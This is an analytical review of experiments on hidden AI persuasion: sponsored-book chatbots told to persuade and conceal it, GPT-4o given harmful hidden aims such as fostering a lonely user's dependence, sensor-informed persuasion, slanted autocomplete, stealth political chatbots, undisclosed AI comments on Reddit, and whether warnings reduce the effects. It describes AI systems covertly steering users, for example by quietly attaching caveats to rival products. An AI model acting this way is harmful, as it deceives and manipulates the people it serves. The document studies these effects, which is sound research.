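For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each of them to choose one from a catalog of 5,495. Software showed them books and randomly marked a fifth of these as sponsored. The sponsored books were no better on average than the others, so people who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time. Any excess over 20% is an estimate of the promotion's effect.

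Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest talked with one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The results did not differ significantly between models.

| Type of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
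| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference on its own. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the rate by about 41 percentage points over chance. Concealing the persuasion cut that effect roughly in half, to about 21 points.

In the transcripts, chatbots that were free to persuade wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. When they had to hide their persuasion, they wrote 29 more words about the sponsored book and were less likely to give the others dull descriptions.

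People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats and warnings to its rivals, which predicted their choice better than praise for the sponsored book did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests one reason people miss this kind of steering. A shopper can see that a chatbot is enthusiastic about one book, but she would have to know the other books already to notice that it has undersold one of them.

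The researchers asked participants whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering, and those who said yes named the products they thought the system had favored. The detection score is the share of those products that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who reported no bias. With the openly enthusiastic chatbot, 22.3% of people reported bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. With the concealing chatbot, the figures were 14.6% and about 68%.

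Everyone then chose between keeping the book and taking a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, which seems too strong because most people in every group took the dollar. The result does show that people who talked with a persuasive chatbot were not noticeably less attached to their choice than people who used a search page.

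When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share of people keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels all along. They learned little new about which books were sponsored, so they may have been reacting to the news that the study was about manipulation.

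### Hidden aims in everyday advice

Shen and colleagues studied beliefs rather than the choices measured in shopping trials. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain pick an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some groups, the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as making a lonely user depend on it. In others, it had a helpful hidden aim or no hidden aim. Before and after the conversation, participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate a related statement, such as the claim that AI can provide emotional support.

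Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, but this average ignores direction and includes the groups whose chatbot had no hidden aim. If one participant goes from 40 to 55 and another from 55 to 40, the average absolute change is 15 points, but their average belief has not changed. The median change in the experiment was near zero.

The comparison between groups is more informative. People whose chatbot had a harmful aim were more likely than the others to move toward the belief it was promoting, with an odds ratio of 2.01. The odds ratio would be about that size if, for example, 46% of them did so compared with 30% of the others. If the others include people whose chatbot had a helpful aim, that chatbot may have pushed them the opposite way, in which case the gap would overstate the effect of a harmful aim compared with no aim.

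The hidden aims were not hard to spot for someone looking for them. Two trained readers rated a small sample of the conversations for how clearly the chatbot was pursuing a hidden aim. Chatbots that had one averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and those without one averaged 1.4. Unlike the readers, who knew what to look for, participants thought they were getting advice. Whether such ratings can predict how far a person's belief will move is a separate question.

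Shen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025), in which people shifted toward harmful options in financial and emotional decisions after talking with an AI that had a hidden aim. Also giving the AI explicit psychological techniques added little to the effect. Such techniques may therefore be unnecessary, because a capable model can find its own ways to pursue an aim.

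### An AI that reads the body

A chatbot can also argue openly without people knowing how it chooses its arguments. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets with sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which always argued against an opinion they held. In two of them, the chatbot received the sensor readings and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. The headset looked and felt the same in all four conversations, and participants did not learn about the sensing until halfway through the study.

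Before they knew, people rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the readings and 2.33 when it did not. Across all the conversations, access to the readings was associated with an extra opinion shift of 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and in 12 of 46 without them.

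With only 24 people, the size of this effect is very uncertain. Its cause is also unclear, because the instructions changed along with the readings. In a preliminary test, four researchers judged whether the chatbot's replies were adapting to emotion. They thought so in 251 of 252 judgments when the model had both the readings and the instructions, but in only 38 when it had the instructions alone. The readings therefore changed what the chatbot wrote, though it may not have identified anyone's feelings correctly. In the main study, replies with the readings contained fewer questions, and a more assertive style might have persuaded people whatever their heart rate.

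### Slant that nobody asked for

The experiments so far gave a chatbot a hidden instruction. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) also studied GPT-4o without one. They had 1,912 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and a 1968 student protest movement that demanded greater representation of ethnic minorities in academia. Some read GPT-4o's default summaries and others the Wikipedia entries. A slant in a model's default output, called latent bias, often comes from opinions and language patterns in its training text, according to PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*.

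The default summaries did influence readers' opinions compared with Wikipedia, but not by much. A press release, AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, quotes a description of the effects as modest, with a warning that they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment used a single reading, so it can't test that. (Kalla's eight-week trial comes closer, though its chatbot had a deliberate slant.)

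Readers of summaries that GPT-4o had been instructed to write from a liberal perspective averaged 3.67 on a five-point opinion scale, while readers of conservative versions averaged 3.36. That gap of 0.31 equals about 8 points on a 0–100 scale. The conservative versions had a statistically significant effect only on readers who were already conservative.

Comparing GPT-4o with Wikipedia measures a difference between two sources but doesn't show which is fairer. If the Wikipedia entries lean one way, a balanced summary would also appear to move people.

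Summaries of product reviews can have a much larger effect. In an experiment described in UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users*, people said they would buy a product in 84% of cases after reading a language model's summary of its reviews, but in only 52% after reading the original reviews. Some of the gap may come from length, because even a fair summary leaves out details that could put a buyer off. People also tend to spend hypothetical money more freely than real money. The researchers tried 18 ways of fixing the models' shortcomings, and none worked for every model and situation.

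### Suggestions while writing

An AI can influence people without addressing them. Neuroscience News describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote with an autocomplete tool that favored one side of issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Their essays reflected the tool's bias, and their own opinions moved toward the side it favored. The article describes them as completely unaware of the influence.

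Suppose a woman is writing about rent caps and an AI writing tool suggests a phrase about protecting families from eviction. If she accepts it, the argument appears in her essay as her own. People sometimes come to believe what they have written, so this could persuade her more than reading the same sentence from a chatbot would. Or the suggestion may have told her something she hadn't considered. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment needs another group that reads the same arguments without writing.

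The writer has less reason to be on guard than someone talking with a salesman, because the tool makes no request and states no position of its own. She can also plausibly attribute her new opinion to having thought about the issue.

### Does knowing reduce the effect?

If hidden persuasion worked only because people didn't suspect it, disclosure would be an easy remedy. Researchers have tested disclosure by warning randomly chosen participants before the conversation, and their results seem to conflict.

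In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, the researchers told 132 people that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. Their belief in the theory fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 points among 333 people who were not told this. The researchers found no credible difference between the two groups.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a different kind of warning did matter. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, ChatGPT defended the consensus among economists to 2,144 Americans who disagreed with it on a subject such as rent control. Beforehand, one group read that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party's sources, and saw a picture of Sam Altman, head of the company that makes ChatGPT, with a politician from that party. This reduced the change in belief by 28%. A milder version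 without the picture reduced it by 23%. Among people who saw a blank screen instead of a warning, 34.4% dropped or reversed their original view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning.

Orchinik and Rand report the largest reduction. Their warning told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Across two trials with 3,208 people, the warning cut the change in political attitudes by 48%.

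The table compares these results with the labelled condition of the shopping trial:

| Trial | What people learned beforehand | Change in the effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Just the Facts* | The AI will try to change your mind | −16% | −56% to +23% |
| *Commercial Persuasion* | The chatbot promotes some books, which have labels | −14% | −37% to +9% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT is biased against your party | −28% | −40% to −16% |
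| Orchinik and Rand | AI models may persuade, manipulate or select information | −48% | −60% to −37% |

The percentages for the conspiracy and shopping trials are the published differences divided by the effect without a warning, so their intervals are approximate. The shopping effect is the 41 points above chance.

Put this way, much of the disagreement disappears. The interval for the conspiracy trial includes both 28% and 48%. The AI still had an effect with disclosure, but the trial can't rule out that disclosure weakened it. The shopping result is also compatible with a reduction of 28%. Its comparison is also weaker than the others because the researchers ran the unlabelled condition in January 2026 and the labelled one in February.

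The 48% figure, or "roughly half", depends on how the reduction is averaged. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and type of warning, then averaged the percentages. The average reduction was 2.06 points, and people who saw no warning moved an average of 8.42 points. Dividing the first number by the second gives a reduction of about 24%. Both calculations are legitimate, since an average of percentages doesn't have to equal a ratio of averages.

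Neither of the two political trials had a group that discussed something neutral, so their percentages are shares of the whole change between two ratings. Some of that change would probably have happened without any persuasion. Suppose ratings move 8 points, 2 of those points come from errors in the first rating, and a warning reduces the movement by 3 points. The reported reduction would be 3 out of 8, or 38%, but the warning would have removed half of the 6 points that the chatbot caused.

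### Why one warning might work better than another

The warnings also differed in content. The notice in *Just the Facts* disclosed an aim but gave no reason to doubt the evidence. The political warnings suggested that the evidence might be one-sided, which may be more useful to know. People who know that a lawyer is arguing for one side may still believe a document he produces, unless they have reason to think he is hiding others.

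The second trial by Orchinik and Rand provides some support for this explanation. One group saw a general warning about selective information, and their attitudes moved 3.2 points less than those of people who saw no warning. Another group also learned which position the AI would argue for, and their attitudes moved 3.5 points less. Disclosing the AI's specific goal therefore had almost no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning, although each estimate has a margin of more than 3 points either way.

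A general remark about bias isn't always enough, though. DiGiuseppe and Robison also told one group that language models can be biased, but not in any particular direction, and that AI companies try to correct this. This group was significantly easier to persuade than people who read that the bias was against their own party. The reassurance about corrections may have weakened the message, or people may find a political opponent more alarming than an imperfect machine.

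Subject matter could also explain some of the difference. A person who believes a photograph is evidence of a conspiracy may change her mind when she learns where it was taken, whatever she thinks of the AI's motives. On housing policy, both sides have reasonable arguments, so it matters more whether she has heard only one side. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

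In the transcripts collected by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, and they were no more dismissive. People using a writing assistant may have less opportunity to argue back because they have no opponent. Neuroscience News reports that warning people about the assistant's bias did not stop their attitudes from shifting. But such a warning may still make the shift smaller, as the warnings in the political trials did.

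Warnings can also change ratings through a demand effect. Someone who has just read that AI can manipulate people may hold her rating steady to show that the AI didn't fool her.

People's ratings of a chatbot's persuasiveness are also a poor guide to how far it changed their opinions. After Wei and colleagues disclosed the sensing, participants rated the chatbot less persuasive, but their opinions did not move correspondingly less. Disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could also have lowered the ratings. One participant knew about the sensing but could not see how it affected any particular reply, saying, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

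A warning can make people more resistant to an AI's arguments without making them better at judging those arguments. The chatbot in the trial by DiGiuseppe and Robison had instructions to remain truthful. If the consensus among economists is right, the warning helped people keep mistaken beliefs. It also slightly reduced their general trust in AI chatbots, whereas the warning tested by Orchinik and Rand had no significant effect on trust. A useful warning would reduce the effect of misleading arguments more than the effect of sound ones. Testing for this requires randomizing both the warning and the quality of the arguments.

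### What people report and what they notice

Claims that people are unaware of an influence rely on self-reports, and people can fail to report something they noticed. In the labelled condition of *Commercial Persuasion*, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote certain books, and a "Sponsored" label appeared next to each one, yet the detection score was only 35.1%. Many participants probably saw the labels but regarded sponsored listings as a normal part of shopping and did not think of the word "bias". The researchers offer a similar explanation.

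If some people who had seen labels answered no, some people without labels may also have noticed the chatbot's enthusiasm and still answered no. Others may have answered no out of embarrassment or to finish the survey sooner, since a yes led to more questions. The concealing chatbot's 9.5% score may therefore understate awareness.

Reports can also err in the other direction. The published scores imply that about 12% of people who used the search page and 10% of those whose chatbot merely listed sponsored books first reported bias, not far below the 14.6% who did so after talking with the concealing chatbot. The groups differed more in accuracy. When people in the search group named a product, they were right about 24% of the time, little better than guessing, while those who had talked with the concealing chatbot were right 68% of the time.

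Researchers should also ask people whom nobody tried to persuade whether their chatbot had an agenda. If 30% of people say that a chatbot with a hidden aim had an agenda, but 20% say so about an ordinary chatbot, then the hidden aim accounts for only 10 of those 30 points, and general suspicion of chatbots accounts for the other 20.

Asking participants about manipulation can also make them suspicious. Shen and colleagues asked how manipulative the chatbot had been, and defined this in the question as having a hidden incentive. A participant who had suspected nothing may then look back over the conversation and find signs of one. They asked this after the second belief rating, so it couldn't affect that rating. But in a study with several sessions, the question would make unsuspecting participants more watchful in the next conversation. Researchers can reduce this problem by starting with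 an open question about what influenced participants, leaving specific questions until the end, and questioning only a random subset before the final session.

Even in a randomized experiment, comparing belief change between participants who noticed the persuasion and those who didn't can be misleading, because noticing isn't randomly assigned. People who notice may be more skeptical to begin with, or may notice because the chatbot pushed them unusually hard.

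In the shopping data, the openly enthusiastic chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by about 41 points over chance, and 22.3% of people reported bias. Even if the chatbot caused all of those people to choose a sponsored book, at least about 19 of the 41 points must have come from people who reported no bias. The same calculation for the concealing chatbot leaves only about 6 points, with a margin of error nearly as large. So a good deal of the open persuasion worked on people who didn't report it, but the evidence that concealed persuasion did so depends on assuming that the people who reported bias were not the only ones persuaded.

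All of these participants were also in a study. Those in the shopping trial had agreed to join research that might deceive them, which could make them more watchful than a customer at home. But a customer is spending her own money and may use the same shopping assistant for months, so she has many more chances to notice that it keeps recommending the same publisher.

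## Does hidden persuasion add up in ordinary chatbot use?

Hidden persuasion had very little effect on people in Kalla's eight-week field experiment. This is the most direct test so far of whether small effects build up when someone uses a chatbot every day and encounters the same subtle bias dozens of times.

The stealth chatbot argued against people's views on an economic policy whenever the policy came up. Using it for eight weeks shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD. In the group that used an ordinary chatbot first, one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD, more than ten times as much. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

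With the SD of 30 assumed in the rent-cap example, the stealth chatbot moved people about 1 point out of 100 and the open conversation moved them about 11. The open conversation's larger effect makes stubborn participants or an insensitive questionnaire unlikely explanations for the small stealth effect. If attitudes followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 SD would produce a change of at most 14 percentage points, less than the 21 observed. Many participants may have started close to the dividing line, so the SD figures are a safer basis for comparison with other trials.

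Kalla's abstract gives no confidence intervals for these effects, so it doesn't show whether the 0.034 SD effect differs from zero. It also omits how many people noticed the slant, how many dropped out and, most important for explaining the result, how often the policy came up.

### Rare exposure or weak persuasion?

The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, an average over everyone assigned to the stealth chatbot, including people who never met its arguments. Suppose the policy is a rent cap. A participant who asks only for recipes gets the same answers from the stealth chatbot as from the ordinary one, so the hidden instructions have no effect on her, but she still counts in the average. The intention-to-treat effect is therefore

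ITT = p × e

where p is the share of people who raise the subject and e is the average effect on those people. Very different combinations produce 0.034 SD:

| Share who raise the policy | Average effect on them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 SD |
| 25% | 0.14 SD |
| 50% | 0.07 SD |
| 100% | 0.034 SD |

If one user in ten raised the policy, the hidden arguments worked nearly as well on those users as the open conversation did, but if everyone raised it, the hidden arguments hardly worked at all. During a campaign that gets everyone asking about rents, the average effect could grow severalfold in the first case but would stay small in the second.

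The published averages can't distinguish rare exposure from weak persuasion. Researchers could use the chat logs to do so by comparing people who raised the policy with the stealth chatbot to people who raised it with the ordinary one. This comparison is fair as long as the stealth chatbot waits for the subject to come up, because its instructions then can't affect which users mention it for the first time. Comparing users of the stealth chatbot who raised the policy with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who ask a chatbot about rent caps probably differ from people who never do.

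This comparison would be imprecise if few people raised the policy. If one in ten did, for example, three equal groups of about 1,050 would each include about 105 of them. The 95% margin of error on the difference between any two groups would then be about 0.27 SD either way, before adjusting for people's first ratings.

Even with the logs, researchers would struggle to distinguish the effect of one strong argument from the combined effect of many weak ones. The two chatbots behave differently after the subject first comes up, and someone annoyed by the stealth chatbot may stop raising it. The number of later exposures would then be partly a result of the treatment.

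Timing complicates the comparison with the open conversation too. That conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, so Kalla probably measured its effect while it was fresh, whereas a hidden argument from the first week had nearly two months to fade. In the *Levers* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36–42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded as much, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD, which is four times the stealth effect instead of ten.

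### Forced and natural exposure

To be persuaded by a message, a person has to receive it and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller and uses it to estimate the cost of persuading voters with chatbots. Simon gives the estimate as $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest because getting people to receive a chatbot's words is expensive, even though generating them costs almost nothing.

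Survey experiments nearly eliminate the problem of getting people to engage with a message, because researchers pay participants to have the conversation. Campaigns can't count on voters to reply. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used AI agents to text voters in 2026. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 recipients (1.7%) had a back-and-forth conversation, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

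The few people who do reply may talk with the chatbot for much longer than participants in an experiment. A partner at Vector Political, a firm that runs such agents, told CBS News that 10–20% of people who reply keep talking for at least an hour. Conversations in the political trials described so far typically lasted less than fifteen minutes. Because few people reply, the trials could overstate a campaign chatbot's effect on the electorate while understating its effect on the people who talk with it longest.

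Some people may be less willing to listen when a campaign uses AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them about a political issue. It reports a penalty for using AI and another for trying to persuade. But people may not know how they would respond to a real message.

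A chatbot that people already use has their attention, but it can influence their views on a subject only if that subject comes up. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from researchers at Princeton University, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was worded. If a hidden slant moved each of those people by 0.36 SD, the average shift among all adults would be 0.03 SD at 8% usage and 0.14 SD at 40%. Fewer people probably ask about any particular economic policy than about an election.

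Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. Kalla is right about exposure, because these experiments estimate how a conversation affects the people who have it. Treating a 10-point effect as a forecast for the whole electorate ignores everyone who would never have that conversation.

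But the 0.034 SD also depends on how much people used the chatbot in this experiment. The chatbot was custom-built, and participants may have kept asking their usual one about some topics. A company that slanted its own popular chatbot might reach the same people more often.

### Would a different slant do more?

People probably talk to chatbots about health far more often than about any one economic policy. Researchers at Rutgers University analyzed about 40 million messages from some 74,000 people in the United States over a year. Of the conversations they could analyze, 22% concerned health, according to Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟*, an Arabic news report. A chatbot with a hidden slant on diet or medicines would therefore have many more chances to influence people.

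The Rutgers researchers also found that people objected to the chatbot's answers in only 1.6% of conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for evidence in 0.22%. Users who didn't object may still have disagreed. The researchers caution that their sample may not represent all American users.

How a chatbot persuades also matters. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model told to argue for one side moved people's opinions. An ordinary informational conversation had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. A chatbot that hides its persuasion has to sound more like an informational one, which suggests that weak persuasion explains at least part of Kalla's result. If concealment halved the effect, as it roughly did in the book-shopping trial, the effect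 on people who raised the policy would be 0.18 SD. About one user in five would then have to raise it to produce an average effect of 0.034 SD.

Kalla's stealth chatbot always argued against the user's view, but ordinary chatbots may support it instead. In the audit described by CITP Blog, 160 ChatGPT users installed a browser extension in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. The extension sent election questions to each person's own ChatGPT account, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated the political slant of the answers on a seven-point scale.

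Turning on ChatGPT's memory moved its answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. This is a shift in the answers, not in anyone's beliefs. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. These results are preliminary, and the shift was not statistically clear among Republicans alone.

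A chatbot that agrees with its users might change their views less than one that disagrees. But agreement could also make people more certain of their views and harder for others to persuade later. Kalla's experiment can't test this because its stealth chatbot never took the user's side.

People may also be easier to influence before they have settled on a view. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, an AI programming agent, to evaluate an advice program for farmers at a fictional cooperative. The analysts made four technical decisions, each with two defensible options, and a coin toss decided which option the agent favored.

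The analysts chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. If the agent favored each option equally often, analysts chose an option about 72 percentage points more often when the agent favored it than when it favored the alternative. Even analysts who already had a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent favored the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

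The agent had less influence on whether to extend the program to every farm, which is closer to a policy opinion. The share in favor was 54% when the agent recommended extending it and 36% when it advised against it. The researchers had strengthened the agents' preferences, and everyone worked with an agent on the decisions it was trying to influence. A few remarks about rents in a conversation about household budgets would be much easier to ignore.

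Eight weeks may also be too short for hidden persuasion to accumulate. Suppose someone discusses the policy once a month, and each conversation has the same initial effect. If each effect shrinks to 42% of its size every month, the total after a year will be only about 20% larger than after two months. If the loss slows after the first month, as the follow-up of British participants suggests, the total after a year will be about 2.6 times the two-month total. Kalla's 0.034 SD would then become 0.09 SD, only a quarter of the immediate effect of one open conversation. This calculation assumes that the effects of hidden arguments fade like those of open ones, and that people don't tire of hidden arguments or start to notice them.

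### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

The University of Zurich's experiment on r/ChangeMyView took place in a more natural setting, where unpaid users had started the discussions themselves. In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team said it wanted to study how persuasive AI is because experts feared that malicious actors could use it to manipulate public opinion.

The Zurich team hid that AI wrote its replies on r/ChangeMyView, but their aim was obvious because everyone there expects replies to try to change the poster's mind. Kalla's participants knew they were using a chatbot but not that it was meant to persuade them. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have also asked for opposing arguments, so their responses are a poor guide to how other people would respond.

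Some posters who awarded deltas to the AI accounts might have changed their minds anyway. To measure the AI's effect, the team could have randomly left half the eligible posts without an AI comment, then compared how many posters in each half changed their minds for any reason. This comparison still wouldn't have measured the opinions of people who read the discussion without posting.

After the experiment became public, Reddit threatened legal action and the university said the team would not publish its findings. Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* used this archive to study how the accounts presented their identities, signaled authority and aligned themselves with other users. This analysis can show which tactics the AI used, but not whether they changed anyone's mind.

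Researchers can also hide AI authorship from people who have agreed to join a study. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes an experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues in which one group talked with a chatbot that posed as a human and another with one that identified itself as an AI. The researchers measured opinions right after the conversation and again five weeks later. Comparing the two groups can show whether the disguise makes a difference.

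### The ethics of covert field trials

Kalla's participants had joined a study, but the people on Reddit had no chance to refuse. Ethics boards generally accept some deception if the risk is small, researchers couldn't answer the question with an open design, and participants learn the truth afterwards. A team posting on a public forum can write to the people who started the discussions, but it can't reach everyone who read them.

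The duty to debrief participants also limits how long researchers can study a hidden influence. Once participants learn about it, they may reconsider their opinions, so a later survey would measure the combined effect of the persuasion and the debrief. Researchers could avoid this by delaying the debrief for a year, but participants would stay deceived until then.

Researchers can reduce the harm by avoiding subjects on which a changed belief might lead to a dangerous decision, or by pushing people in opposite directions. Kalla's chatbot did the latter by arguing against each person's view. With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, such a trial should have little effect on the overall balance of opinion, although individuals may still end up with views they would not otherwise have held.

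These precautions also limit what the trials can show. Researchers can't ethically spend months making lonely people dependent on a chatbot, or slant the answers thousands of voters receive about a close election, but someone less scrupulous could try either. A small effect in a mild trial therefore doesn't rule out a larger one from a more aggressive campaign.

The audit described on the CITP Blog avoided some of these problems by studying the chatbot's existing answers without adding a slant. Participants could read every answer before sharing it and hide any part. Researchers could use this kind of data to see how often a slant occurs, then measure its effect by showing the same answers to people in an ordinary experiment. The estimate would be rough, because people read answers to their own questions differently from answers a researcher gives them.

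### Where are the effects outside experiments?

In November 2026, eight days before Kalla's paper appeared, Tadepalli argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power seen in experiments does not carry over to the real world. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so he would expect to see their effects if they were as persuasive as the experiments suggest. He thinks this gap might also mean that AI progress on other tasks that are hard to grade, such as research, will look better in tests than in practice.

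Simon argues that the gap exists because getting people to listen is harder than being persuasive. The 2026 midterms offer some support. Graphika, a firm that analyzes social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations probably fail to reach a wide audience.

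Much of the evidence from those elections, though, concerns AI-generated ads rather than chatbots. Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified almost 300 such ads, and more than $187 million was spent on promoting them. One showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Talarico won, but the ad may still have lost him votes, since nobody knows what his margin would have been without it. Even if the ad failed, that would be weak evidence about chatbots, because a video can't answer a viewer's objections.

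Even if chatbots were as persuasive in campaigns as in experiments, the effects might be too small to see in an election result. CBS News reports that Vector Political's 3 million texts led to more than 35,000 conversations. If each conversation had the 21-point effect of Kalla's open conversation, about 7,400 people would have changed their minds, and many would probably have changed back before voting. Those changes would be hard to detect in polls or vote counts when spread across several races. Katie Harbath, a political consultant, told CBS News that campaigns are still experimenting with the technology.

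Opposing campaigns can also cancel each other out. If chatbots for two rival candidates each win over 1,000 of the other's supporters, 2,000 people have changed their minds but the election result is the same. Similarly, parties continue to buy campaign ads, although *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites an estimate that ads change vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

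The lack of visible effects is therefore good evidence that chatbots are not already swinging elections on their own, but weak evidence that they persuade people less in real campaigns than in experiments. With so few conversations, the visible effects could be much the same whether or not chatbots are less persuasive in campaigns. CNA also reports warnings that some covert operations may have gone undetected, and that false content could gradually erode trust in institutions without affecting a particular election.

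Simon's argument about attention applies less to the companies that run popular chatbots, because their users already come to them with questions. Kalla's experiment tests that situation more closely, and its small effect suggests that a company could not easily change many minds about one policy by slanting its answers when the subject comes up. But even a real effect of 1 percentage point would mean 100,000 changed answers among 10 million users. A company could also slant its answers on many subjects or have the chatbot raise them itself, neither of which Kalla tested.

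## Can an experiment tell manipulation from honest persuasion?

A randomized trial can show that a chatbot changed people's beliefs, but the size of the change doesn't show whether it persuaded them fairly. Suppose one chatbot accurately tells people what happened to rents in a city that capped them, while another invents a wave of evictions. If both raise average support for rent caps by 9 points, the measured effects are the same. To find out whether a chatbot manipulated people, researchers need more evidence than ratings from before and after a conversation, and they need a definition of manipulation, which philosophers still dispute.

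### What makes influence manipulative

In their trials at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues adopt a version of the view that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. They contrast it with rational persuasion, in which someone offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if those reasons hold up when the other person examines them. A manipulator gets around that examination, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. But a lie doesn't always bypass reasoning. Someone who believes a made-up claim about evictions can reason flawlessly from it to the conclusion that rents should be capped.

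Another account, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user doesn't know about. This fits a chatbot that secretly works for a bookseller, but it fits a guilt trip less well, since people can often recognize one and still give in.

The philosopher Robert Noggle focuses instead on the "faulty mental state" a manipulator produces in the other person, such as a false belief or fear out of proportion to the danger. This covers both the lie and the guilt trip. But someone has to judge which mental states are faulty, and people who disagree about rent caps may also disagree about how much a tenant should fear eviction. Intention matters too, because a person who passes on a rumor she believes can give her listener a false belief without manipulating anyone.

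These accounts suggest different experiments. If manipulation bypasses reasoning, researchers can tell a chatbot to use techniques that bypass it and see whether the chatbot becomes more persuasive. If manipulation is hidden influence, they can tell participants the chatbot's aim and see whether the change in belief survives. If manipulation leaves people with false beliefs, they can use questions with known answers and count how many people end up believing a wrong one.

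Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. In their view, manipulation always harms the process, because it undermines a person's ability to decide for herself, even if she doesn't change her mind. It harms the outcome only if it succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for her. A chatbot that frightens someone into a medical check-up she needed has harmed the process but not the outcome. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause harm on that scale, so they measure small changes in beliefs and choices.

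### The Google DeepMind trials

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India). They randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions. In "explicit steering", the model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative techniques. In "non-explicit steering", it had the hidden goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive. The control group turned over six cards with one-sided arguments or reviews.

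In the policy studies, participants rated a proposal that the researchers had picked at random. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping pill that works fast but can leave people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

The researchers counted a belief as stronger if someone who already leaned towards the promoted side, or started at exactly 50, moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. People who started on the other side counted as changing sides if they crossed the middle. Participants could then act on their choice, sometimes by giving up part of a real bonus. The table shows the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts:

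| Subject and outcome | Slanted cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and manipulative techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: stronger belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
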